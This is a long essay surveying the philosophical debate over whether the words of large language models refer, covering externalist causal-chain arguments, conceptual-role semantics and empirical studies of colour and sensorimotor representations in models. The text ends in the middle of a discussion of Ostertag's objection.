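# Do the words of large language models refer? Mandelkern and Linzen, Piantadosi and Hill, and their critics

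## What does it mean to ask whether a language model's words refer?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text that reads much like the text people write. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the words in it refer, that is, whether they stand for things in the world as the words in an ordinary letter do. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) introduces the question with two cases adapted from Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). In one, ants wandering through the sand at a picnic happen to trace a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence.

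Luke is wrong. Giuseppe Peano gave arithmetic a set of axioms, but Kurt Gödel proved that axioms of this kind always leave some arithmetical statements undecided. To be wrong, Luke must have made a claim about somebody, and that person is Peano. The ants made no claim. A passer-by can read a sentence into their trail, but then the meaning comes from the passer-by, whereas Luke's message means what it does even if nobody opens it. If a language model prints the same sentence, is its output like the ants' trail or like Luke's message?

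If a model's words don't refer, its sentences may not be true or false. Suppose "Peano" in the model's output refers to nobody. Then the sentence containing it is, in itself, neither true nor false. People who complain that a chatbot got a date wrong usually assume that the sentence itself is false. A sceptic can still make sense of the complaint, because a reader who takes the output for a claim will come away with a false belief. On this account the mistake is in the reader's interpretation and not in the text, so the way people talk about chatbots doesn't show whether the words refer.

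### Reference, meaning and form

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for, as between "Peano" and Peano. Meaning is a looser notion. The standard reason for distinguishing the two is an example from Gottlob Frege, which Piantadosi and Hill (2022) discuss in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, yet people once used the two terms without knowing that they referred to the same object. Someone could understand both terms and still be surprised to hear that the morning star is the evening star, but nobody is surprised to hear that the morning star is the morning star. So the meaning of these terms includes something besides the planet.

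The two papers disagree about how far meaning depends on reference. Mandelkern and Linzen write that nearly everyone takes meaning to require reference. Piantadosi and Hill think much of meaning lies in conceptual role, the part a concept plays in thought through its relations to other concepts, and they treat reference as an optional ingredient. On their view, a model's words could mean a good deal without referring to anything, so whether the words refer and whether they mean anything may be questions with different answers.

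Saul Kripke also distinguished semantic reference from speaker's reference. In his example, two people see Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One says, "Jones is raking the leaves." The semantic reference of "Jones" is Jones, but the speaker's reference is Smith, the man the speaker means to talk about. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only about semantic reference and leave aside whether a model itself refers to anything, as a speaker does. They deliberately use "word" for any concrete string of symbols, whether or not it means something. Models plainly produce words in that sense, as do the ants, so the argument can be about whether those words refer.

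Form is the observable side of language, apart from its meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) count marks on paper, pixels, bytes and the movements of a speaker's mouth as form. They take meaning to be a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. The ants' trail and Luke's message have roughly the same form, so something other than form must make Luke's message a statement about Peano.

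### How a model learns from text

A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly to make the token that did follow more probable. Over the whole text, this reduces the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens), which is larger when the model gives lower probabilities to the tokens that actually occur. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

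Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, compares this with the cloze test that the psychologist Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953, in which students fill in a missing word. His example is a line of Shakespeare, "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou", where the missing word is "viewest". A student can pass such a test by memorising the sonnets. Models mostly cannot, because they have room to memorise only a small fraction of their training data, so they have to pick up regularities that let them guess well. What those regularities amount to is contested. In training, every input is a string and every target is a piece of a string, and the procedure never checks a word against the thing it stands for.

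### The argument from form

That last fact is what gives scepticism its pull. A model that learns from text alone has never tasted or touched an apple and could not sort apples from oranges if someone put them in front of it. It is hard to see how its word "apples" could get hold of apples. Mandelkern and Linzen state the worry in order to answer it, and set out as an argument it comes to this:

1. A language model receives only form.
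2. Form does not fix what a word refers to.
3. So a language model's words do not refer.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, and the picnic example is enough to establish it, since the same form appears twice but refers only once. But the conclusion doesn't quite follow from the two premises. Even if the model receives only form, and form can't fix reference, something the model never receives might fix it. The sceptic also has to assume that whatever gives a word its reference must reach the speaker, as experience, belief or some practical ability. Mandelkern and Linzen reject that assumption, drawing on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as the word's history. Piantadosi and Hill could accept the whole argument and give up little of their own view, since they don't think meaning depends on reference.

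Much of the literature discusses this dispute in terms of grounding, meaning whatever connects a system's words or internal states to things outside language. The term covers too many different things, and Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five of them, which Rhee (2026) summarises in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents, and sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and action. The other three are the relations of words to other words, the coordination of understanding between people in conversation, and the link between language and stored knowledge. The argument from form is about referential grounding, but the apple example relies on sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that referential grounding requires sensorimotor grounding, but they also deny that relations among words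 are enough to provide it.

### The octopus test

The best-known case for scepticism about language models is a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. Two people are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually replaces one of the correspondents. It manages small talk well. But in the retelling by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, the deception collapses when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, because the octopus has never had any access to the world the messages were about. Piantadosi and Hill illustrate the same difficulty with coconuts. If the octopus were asked which of several objects is a coconut, its fluency with the word "coconut" wouldn't help. Knowing which words tend to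 occur near "coconut" wouldn't help either, since the octopus doesn't know what those words refer to.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn ...". Their claim is about what the training data lacks, so larger models and better test scores would not refute it.

This claim is closely related to the argument from form but, as Mandelkern and Linzen note, it is different. Bender and Koller are concerned with what a system can learn, and with meaning in a sense broader than reference. They don't directly consider whether a system that has failed to learn meanings could still produce meaningful language, so they could be right about learning even if the sceptic about reference is wrong. Suppose the octopus can't tell a coconut from a rock. That doesn't settle whether the word "coconut" refers to coconuts when the octopus sends it down the cable.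 Luke's case is a reason to hesitate before concluding that it doesn't, since his message is about Peano even though he knows next to nothing about him.

### The range of positions

Søgaard sorts the debate using a distinction between inferential semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to one another (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), and referential semantics, which concerns how text relates to the world. He then asks whether reference, if models have it, comes from their internal structure or their external connections, and whether all models have it or only chatbots. These distinctions yield sixteen possible positions, and he finds defenders for five of them.

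The most sceptical view is that models have syntax but no semantics. Søgaard attributes this view to John Searle and to Bender and Koller. Piantadosi and Hill represent the view that models have inferential but not referential semantics. Ellie Pavlick, and Søgaard in earlier work, hold that models have both, because the structure of their internal representations mirrors the structure of the world. Søgaard groups Mandelkern and Linzen with Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who also derive reference from outside the model, through the chains of communication it takes part in. Patrick Butlin, and Coelho Mollo and Millière in a 2023 version of their work, attribute reference only to chatbots, which developers have trained further on dialogue and human feedback. Søgaard himself argues for a sixth position, that all language models have both kinds of semantics and that reference has both internal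 and external sources. He suggests that colour words get their reference more naturally from internal structure, and proper names from communication.

The map is useful, but it makes some people look more committed than they are. Mandelkern and Linzen set out to rebut one argument that models' words do not refer, and they expressly do not claim to have shown that the words do. Søgaard suspects that the "no semantics" camp, if pressed, would concede that models have inferential semantics, since they draw too many correct inferences for anyone to want to deny it outright. On internal grounds, he thinks the evidence supports what he calls weak reference, a match between a model's representations and some other representation of the world, such as the internal states of an image-processing network or recordings of brain activity. In strong reference, the word "Peano" stands for Peano himself.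 Getting from weak to strong reference takes a further argument, because matching a representation of something is not obviously the same as standing for it.

Two other papers fit the scheme badly. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is sceptical, but it bases its reply to Mandelkern and Linzen on the intentions that speakers need to borrow a word's reference from others, not on the poverty of form. Rhee, a physicist, accepts much of the externalist case but argues for a derivative kind of reference, more qualified than the human kind, which models may inherit from human usage and which training stores as numerical relations inside the network. Practitioners also seem divided. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some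 non-trivial sense, though the question was about understanding, not reference.

### Text-only models and the models of 2026

The models that started this debate could fairly be described as "trained on text alone", but the leading models no longer can. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, takes in images as well as text and can use software tools, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic 2026) reports further gains in vision and substantial progress on robotics evaluations. Smaller models can also handle more than text. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins 2026) presents one from Google that is small enough for a laptop. The term "LLM" is now used more broadly as well, and van Duijn and colleagues apply it to models that also process images and tool commands.

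For such models, the first premise of the argument from form is false as it stands, because a photograph of an apple owes its pattern to an apple, which a sentence about apples need not do. An agent that uses tools can also get some feedback from the world on its use of words such as "delete" and "file", for example when it deletes a file and then can't open it. Van Duijn and colleagues think that this weakens the octopus argument. But they caution that the feedback mostly arrives as more text in the model's context window, the material available to it while it works, and that it changes the parameters only if developers use records of such sessions for further training. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether acting in this way alters the model's representations of language.

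It also matters which word one asks about. Images may help a model's word "apple" refer to apples, but they can help very little with "Peano". Peano died in 1932, and a model in 2026, like Luke, gets its information about him almost entirely from writing. Even a portrait of him in the training data would need a caption to identify him. The text-only case therefore still matters for most proper names, and if a current model's "Peano" does refer to Peano, its ability to process images is unlikely to be the reason.

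## Can words have meaning without reference?

Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus can't find a coconut, but they deny that this leaves its words without meaning. They object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. They counter with several ordinary expressions whose meaning seems to come from something other than reference.

### The argument from examples

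Some expressions are meaningful even though they refer to nothing. People understand the phrase "perpetual motion machine", although such a machine is physically impossible and the phrase therefore cannot have a referent. San Francisco has no king, but it makes sense to say that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio. Piantadosi and Hill also list "justice" and "wit" as words with no discernible referent.

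Postage stamps exist and are easy to picture, but none of the features in the picture seems necessary. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Someone who knows the word can judge such cases as they come up without having considered every possible stamp in advance, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference can't determine the concept. People know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. The concept depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and it changes when they do. Once credit cards became a form of payment, everybody knew that they could buy stamps with one.

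Piantadosi and Hill borrow an example from the philosopher Ned Block, the physics equation f = ma, or force equals mass times acceleration. The equation describes how the three quantities constrain one another, without quite defining any of them. For example, if the force stays the same and the mass doubles, the acceleration halves. Most people who can use the equation have only a vague idea of what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about it still seem meaningful.

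These examples don't all support the same conclusion. The claim that reference does not determine meaning, so that two terms for the same planet can differ in meaning, is weaker than the claim that meaning does not need reference. The stamp and f = ma examples can support only the weaker claim, since stamps exist and, presumably, so does mass. Even for the weaker claim, the stamp example establishes a little less than Piantadosi and Hill want. It shows that knowing a word is different from having surveyed the things it applies to. Someone who thinks that "stamp" gets its meaning from stamps can agree, because a word can apply to things its users have never come across.

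The claim that meaning doesn't need reference rests on the phrases "perpetual motion machine" and "king of San Francisco". Both are meaningful though they refer to nothing, but they are built from words that do refer. There are machines, there have been kings, and San Francisco is a city. In a text-only model, as the sceptic describes it, none of the words refers to anything. "Justice" and "wit" would be better evidence, since they are single words, but one could reply that "wit" refers to a quality some people have. So the examples leave open whether a whole vocabulary could be meaningful if none of its words referred, which is the question text-only models raise.

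Piantadosi and Hill are more cautious than their title suggests. They distance themselves from the more radical view, which they associate with Wittgenstein and Quine, that reference plays no role in meaning. They think reference, like colour, matters to some concepts and not to others. They also think that meaning comes in degrees. "Water" meant something before anyone knew that water was H₂O, and the discovery enriched a concept people already had.

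Piantadosi and Hill also argue that nobody can tell what a model means from its architecture, its training data or the objective it optimises, because meaning depends on how its internal states relate to one another. If they are right, we can't conclude that a system means nothing just because it was built to predict words. We should also be wary of inferring meaning from good answers, though Piantadosi and Hill count success on reasoning and question-answering tasks as partial evidence that models have learned conceptual roles.

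### Why text might reveal conceptual roles

Piantadosi and Hill argue that predicting text could put the right relations into a model because human concepts generated the text. A physicist can work back from measurements of the moon's motion to a theory of the gravity that causes it, and a learner might likewise work back from sentences to the concepts that produced them. If people infer from "she bought a stamp" that she paid for something, their writing will tend to be consistent with that inference, so learning it would help a model predict what they write.

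Piantadosi and Hill also borrow a result from the study of dynamical systems. In 1980 Norman Packard and colleagues showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of one variable over time, by plotting that variable against its own earlier values. In the analogy, text is a partial record of a much richer process of thought. Piantadosi and Hill use the result to argue that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover from text, though they don't claim that the theorem applies to language.

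That seems right, but the moon example also shows its limits. An astronomer knows that the numbers in the table are positions of the moon. Someone who received the same numbers without labels might find the same mathematical law without knowing that it concerned a moon. One can recover only a structure from the numbers alone, which is enough for conceptual role but not for reference.

### The colour experiments

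Colour is a good test case because psychologists have measured how similar colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used 330 colour chips, each named by 51 people. They kept the 18 most common colour terms and located each one in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance corresponds to perceived difference. They then took the internal vectors for the same terms from three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and tested whether terms with similar vectors named similar colours.

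The vectors for colour terms matched the structure of colour space to a modest degree. When the terms appeared in identical sentence frames such as "the skirt is red", BERT's best layer reached a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Shuffling the colours removed the effect. A second test fitted a linear map from the vectors to the colour space, and BERT scored 0.76 after the map's score on shuffled colours was subtracted. But fastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23 and 0.72 on the same two tests. Apparently, a good part of the structure of colour is reflected in which words occur near each other. Piantadosi and Hill say that a text-trained model can recover "key geometry of color space", but these results support a weaker claim than that phrase suggests.

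Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried something closer to grounding. They gave a model a prompt that paired colour names with RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen, so that (255, 0, 0) went with "red". The prompt covered the primary and secondary colours and various shades of red. They then asked the model to name colours that were not in the prompt, such as navy blue. They added a control for memorisation because the web is full of tables of colour codes. In this control, they rotated the whole colour space, so that every name went with a wrong code but the relations among the colours stayed the same. In another condition, they scrambled the names at random.

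GPT-3, the largest model they tested, named 23% of the unseen colours correctly in the true space, 21% in the rotated spaces and 11% in the scrambled one. For compass directions on a small grid, it scored 30%, 29% and 8%. None of the four smaller models scored above 11% on colours in the true space. The scoring was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", but this applied to all three conditions, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

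This is better evidence for Piantadosi and Hill than the correlations are, because GPT-3 apparently had the relations among colours already and needed only a few examples to match them to the codes. But the control is also awkward for them, because GPT-3 did almost as well when "red" went with the wrong code. Its knowledge of how colour words relate fitted the true assignment and the rotated ones about equally, so it needed the examples in the prompt to determine which one to use.

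### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have covered much more of the vocabulary than colour words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales were for rating, for example, how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others were for rating how much one experiences the thing through each of the senses, or through actions with the hands, mouth and other parts of the body. For each scale and model, they checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

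| Kind of scale | Comparisons | No evidence that the model agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (pleasantness, excitement, size and others) | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4, whose training data included images, had all six of the sensory and motor successes. Its improvement over the text-only GPT-3.5 was also larger on scales more closely associated with vision. That association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, but for only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. These models differ in many ways besides images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of visual training. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) add in a commentary, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, that if language already carries a good deal of sensory information, it is hard to say where linguistic knowledge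 ends and sensory knowledge begins.

A later experiment illustrates that difficulty. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensory and motor ratings. The correlation between its pattern of similarities among words and the human pattern rose from 0.192 to 0.724, and training on Dutch ratings raised the English figure to 0.577. The training gave the model more numbers that people had written down, but no new sense. Piantadosi and Hill could welcome this result, because it suggests that facts about touch and taste can enter a conceptual role as relations like any others. However, when Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers instead of ratings, its ratings of individual words came no closer to people's on average, so what it learns seems to depend heavily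 on the form of the training.

Abstract words should be the easiest to explain by conceptual role, since "justice" has no referent on Piantadosi and Hill's account. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 293 abstract nouns. They asked for the properties or situations that came to mind for each noun and sorted the answers into four categories. The models gave more verbal associations than people do, and fewer emotions and inner states. No model's profile correlated with the human one above about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97, and larger models did not do reliably better.

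When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate nouns on named scales such as emotion or morality, the best correlation was about 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did do better on this task. So the models can apply these categories when someone names them, but don't bring them up as people do. It isn't clear how much this counts against conceptual role, since two people might draw the same inferences about justice even if one thinks first of courts and the other of anger. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside Google's Gemma models that track categories such as "social". Amplifying these features led the models to list more properties of the matching kind. This evidence is closer to what Piantadosi and Hill ask for than any rating is, because it concerns the models' internal states.

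The newer results mostly favour the modest version of their view. Models trained on text reproduce much of the human pattern, with the largest gaps for concepts that involve the body or feelings. But these experiments measure how human-like a model's conceptual roles are, not whether its words refer. Matching human ratings of "coconut", even all of them, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's word to refer to coconuts.

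### Can a structure fix its own interpretation?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that even if a model had all the relations right, its words still wouldn't have meaning. They use the case most favourable to conceptual role, the word "and", which doesn't stand for any object. Two rules supposedly capture its meaning: one may infer "A and B" from A and B taken separately, and one may infer either part from "A and B". They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's use of "and" follows both rules. But an electronic component called an AND-gate has the same structure. It outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The digits can stand for high and low voltage, bright and dim, or any other pair of states, so having this structure isn't enough to make something about truth.

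Even if one insists that the digits stand for truth and falsity, the pattern doesn't settle which is which:

| A | B | Output | Reading 1 as true | Reading 0 as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | true, true → true | false, false → false |

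If 1 means true, the gate computes "and". If 0 means true, the output is true whenever at least one input is, so the same gate computes "or". Adding "not" to the system doesn't help, because swapping true and false throughout leaves "not" unchanged and turns "and" into "or" and "or" into "and". The rotated colours are a less tidy example of the same problem.

The best reply, I think most defenders of conceptual role would agree, is that a role takes in more than a table.

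People act on what they take to be true. Someone who accepts that the milk is off and the bread is stale throws out both, while someone who accepts the same sentence with "or" first checks which one is bad. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe conceptual role as covering the guidance of action as well as reasoning. For a model that only prints text, the reading that swaps "and" and "or" is strange but hard to exclude, since one could treat everything the model prints as a denial. That reading fits much worse for an agent that deletes two files when a user asks it to delete "a and b". But this reply makes meaning depend on what a system does, whereas Piantadosi and Hill looked only to relations among its internal states.

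Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion about "and" also depends on their main argument, which concerns intentions. They say that "and" expresses conjunction only if the sentences it joins express something that can be true or false, and they think a model's sentences don't. Anyone who rejects the argument about intentions can accept the point about AND-gates and still hold that a model's "and" expresses conjunction.

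### Getting from words to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more willing to grant that a model could grasp the meaning of "and". They suggest that inferences may exhaust the meaning of logical words, so a model that learned the inferences might have their whole meaning. But they treat logical words as a small exception. For most words, relations to other words lead only to more words, as they would for someone learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

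The stamp example runs into this difficulty. Piantadosi and Hill say that having the right relations allows a person to determine what a word refers to. If you know that people attach stamps to letters, you can find the stamps, provided you can already find the letters. But if "letter", "attach" and "pay" have only their relations to other words, those relations don't determine which things are stamps. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that reference is optional on their view, so "stamp" may keep the rest of its meaning without it. That reply is consistent, but we would then need another theory to determine whether a model's words refer.

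On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, an internal state represents something if it meets two conditions. First, it must carry information about that thing through some causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use that information. Second, it must have the function of carrying that information, which it gets from a history of selection. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is why hearts persisted. Having a function makes error possible. Cells in the visual system that evolved to detect edges make an error when they respond as if to an edge that isn't there, but smoke without fire isn't an error because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire.

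Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions. Models are causally connected to the world through the people who wrote their training text, and most people are connected to enriched uranium in the same way. The selection history comes first from preference tuning, in which developers train a model further on human judgements of which answers are better. If the judges prefer accurate answers, training favours internal states that help to produce them, and those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. One might object that judges reward what they believe, so training selects for agreement with the judges. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model's states can have this function even if the model is inaccurate, but this answers the objection only if training selected for accuracy.

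Coelho Mollo and Millière also think, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in limited domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal states encoded which squares were the player's own, the opponent's or empty. When they altered the encoding of a square, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a game, unlike most text, has fixed rules and a handful of objects.

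Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree most sharply with Piantadosi and Hill over an imaginary case. Suppose a newly initialised model had, by coincidence, exactly the same parameters as a fully trained one. The two would produce the same text, and their internal states would stand in the same relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the untrained model's states would represent nothing, because they have no history. Piantadosi and Hill seem committed to saying that the two models' states have the same meaning, at least apart from reference. If the question includes reference, examining the internal states won't be enough to answer it.

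Rhee accepts that relations among words don't amount to reference, but he thinks a model could inherit reference only through those relations. People visit Paris, govern it and argue about it, and this affects which words they write near "Paris". He calls the pattern of uses, contrasts and corrections that goes with a name its referential profile, and he describes how training might separate one profile from another. If p(v) is the probability the model gives a candidate next token v, the gradient of the loss with respect to v's score is p(v) − 1 if v is the token that follows, and p(v) if it isn't. When the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", training therefore raises the score of "France" and lowers the score of every other candidate, including "Texas", in proportion to that candidate's probability. Over many sentences, the model comes to treat Paris in France and Paris in Texas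 differently.

This is a plausible account of how a model distinguishes the two cities, though Rhee regards the evidence from inside models as indirect. Even so, a profile can't be what makes a name refer. A model may well have a fuller profile for Sherlock Holmes than for Peano, including an address, a friend and a violin. Yet only Peano existed, and the difference between the names lies in how people came to use them.

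## Can a model's words refer because of their history?

Mandelkern and Linzen build their argument on that difference. They hold that a word refers to a thing because of the word's natural history, meaning the causal and historical links between a community's use of the word and the thing. A speaker's words can refer because of this history even if the speaker knows nothing about it. Most of the argument is about people, and they discuss models only near the end.

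### Luke's mistake

Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." This is his only substantial belief about Peano, and it is true of Gödel instead. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, attributes to Frege and Russell the older view that a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it. On that view, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and his text message would be true. But the message is false, so his "Peano" must refer to Peano.

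A defender of the older view could look for a better description. Perhaps Luke can infer that the man's contemporaries called him "Peano", which is true of Peano and not of Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen, adapting a reply of Kripke's, imagine that both men's contemporaries called them "Georg Kreisel" and that later writers gave them the names we know. Luke's inference would then be false, but his word "Peano" would still refer to Peano. Another candidate is "the man people around me call Peano". This picks out the right man, but only because the people around Luke already refer to him, so we would still need to know how they do it.

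### Kripke's chain and Putnam's examples

Kripke's answer is a chain of communication. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who talk to other people, and the name spreads. Someone who later picks up the name "Richard Feynman" may know only that he is a famous physicist, and be unable to say how he differs from Murray Gell-Mann. That speaker still refers to Feynman, because the name reached them through a chain that starts with him. Kripke also requires each person who picks up the name to have a certain intention, which matters a good deal when the speaker is a machine. Mandelkern and Linzen call the initial naming an idealisation. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, emphasises that people usually tie a name to its bearer many times after the first naming, as they meet him and use his name. This helps to explain how a name's reference can change although the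 first naming can't.

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, makes a similar point about words for substances with his Twin Earth case. He imagines a planet where the liquid in the oceans, which people there call "water", has a long chemical formula that he abbreviates as XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell it from our water. English speakers who lived before anyone knew the formula H₂O had the same beliefs about what they drank as their counterparts on Twin Earth, but "water" referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, this is simply because H₂O is in the history of our word and XYZ is in the history of theirs. They reject the objection that "water" changed its meaning when chemists found the formula, since the chemists discovered something about water and did not redefine the word.

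Putnam's other example concerns elms and beeches, which many people can't tell apart. If such a person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so that person's word "beech" refers to beeches. This is partly because of the word's history and partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts, using "beech" for whatever tree the experts use it for. Putnam calls this a division of linguistic labour. A person can acquire a word without any way of recognising what it applies to, provided that other people in the community have one.

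If these cases are right, a speaker can refer to something while being wrong about it and unable to recognise it, and two speakers who share all their beliefs can refer to different things. The argument from form depends on the assumption that whatever gives a word its reference must reach the speaker, and that assumption no longer looks safe.

### From Luke to the model

Suppose a developer trains a model on the sentence Luke read, and the model then prints that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Whether Luke's word refers doesn't depend on his beliefs, experience or skills, so the model's lack of these doesn't show that its word fails to refer. The model receives only a string of symbols, but a person wrote that string, using a name passed down from people who knew Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a model's inputs are "forms with particular histories of referential use".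 The model has no access to these histories, but neither does Luke, who wrongly thinks that his word leads back to the person who discovered incompleteness.

If a model's use of "Peano" traces back to Peano through the right kind of chain, then it refers to Peano, even if the model has no beliefs about him, no experience of him and no ability to pick him out. This conditional is enough to defeat the argument from form, but it leaves open whether the chain is of the right kind. Mandelkern and Linzen think that depends mainly on whether the model belongs to a speech community in the relevant way, and they say they have no decisive considerations for or against.

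Their positive evidence is slight. Models converse in ordinary-looking ways, so they look closer to Luke than to the ants. But the sceptic already grants that models look like speakers. A better argument would start from how the output depends on the input. If everyone had called the man "Bianchi", the model would have printed "Bianchi", whereas the ants would have walked exactly as they did. Even this dependence can't be sufficient for reference, since a parrot's squawk depends on what people said to it in much the same way.

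Membership might also require drawing some of the inferences that other members draw, such as the inference from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen think language models can meet this requirement, because connections between words are what they learn. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn against making membership too easy, since Putnam himself required speakers to have certain intentions. Rhee worries that the appeal to history makes reference "too thin", as if it were only a link from a printed word back to an object, and asks how inherited reference guides what the model does. One could answer that Luke refers to Peano even though his connection to Peano is just as thin and his one false belief guides him badly.

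### Izzy

Luke's case doesn't show that a speaker can borrow a name without ordinary contact with the world. Luke has never met Peano, but he has met plenty of people and heard them use names, and he grew up among the things that most of his words stand for. A sceptic could say that a speaker must already have a good deal of this contact to borrow a name.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a case that removes this contact. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only link to the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it competently, and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and Luke's sentence about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that he refers to Peano.

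This argument is persuasive about isolation but less so about models, because Izzy has a human brain and, judging by his first message, strongly wants to leave. Someone who thinks that reference requires a mental capacity that models lack can say that Izzy has it.

The paper first circulated in 2023, and in an earlier draft Mandelkern and Linzen drew a bolder conclusion from Izzy. They acknowledged that someone might call the case impossible or say that Izzy differs from a model in some important way, but they said that the two cases seem analogous and concluded that "both Izzy and LMs can refer". In the published version, they use the example only to show that isolation from the world is no special puzzle. They also wrote in the draft that, once we see how our own words refer, it looks "much more likely" that models' words refer in the same way, but in the published version they say only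 that the histories of the inputs are enough for reference "in principle".

Mandelkern and Linzen also made two smaller changes between the draft and the published version. In a footnote to the draft, they conceded that the reference of a model's words might be highly indeterminate if it was trained on text from many communities, though they thought the same was true of people on a smaller scale. In the published footnote, they instead refer to their discussion of how to interpret ambiguous words. They also added a fallback argument that even if models don't belong to our speech community, their words might refer because models are causally sensitive to how intelligible their data are, a reason given by Lederman and Mahowald (2024) in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*

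### Why water and not oxygen?

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that even the conditional is too strong. He uses "naïve externalism" for the view that a word's history grounds its reference. He grants that Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly endorse this view, but he thinks their quick argument that models' words can refer depends on it.

His objection uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's account of explanation. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause that makes the difference between them. Ostertag's example is paresis, a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis. If John has paresis and José and Maryan don't, we can explain the difference by saying that John had untreated syphilis and they didn't. The same fact would not explain why John developed paresis and another patient with untreated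 syphilis did not.

In the Twin Earth case, history explains why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because English speakers have dealt with H₂O and never with XYZ. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every molecule of H₂O contains an oxygen atom, so any historical chain that leads from the word back to H₂O also leads back to oxygen. Adding an initial naming doesn't help, because oxygen was present then too.

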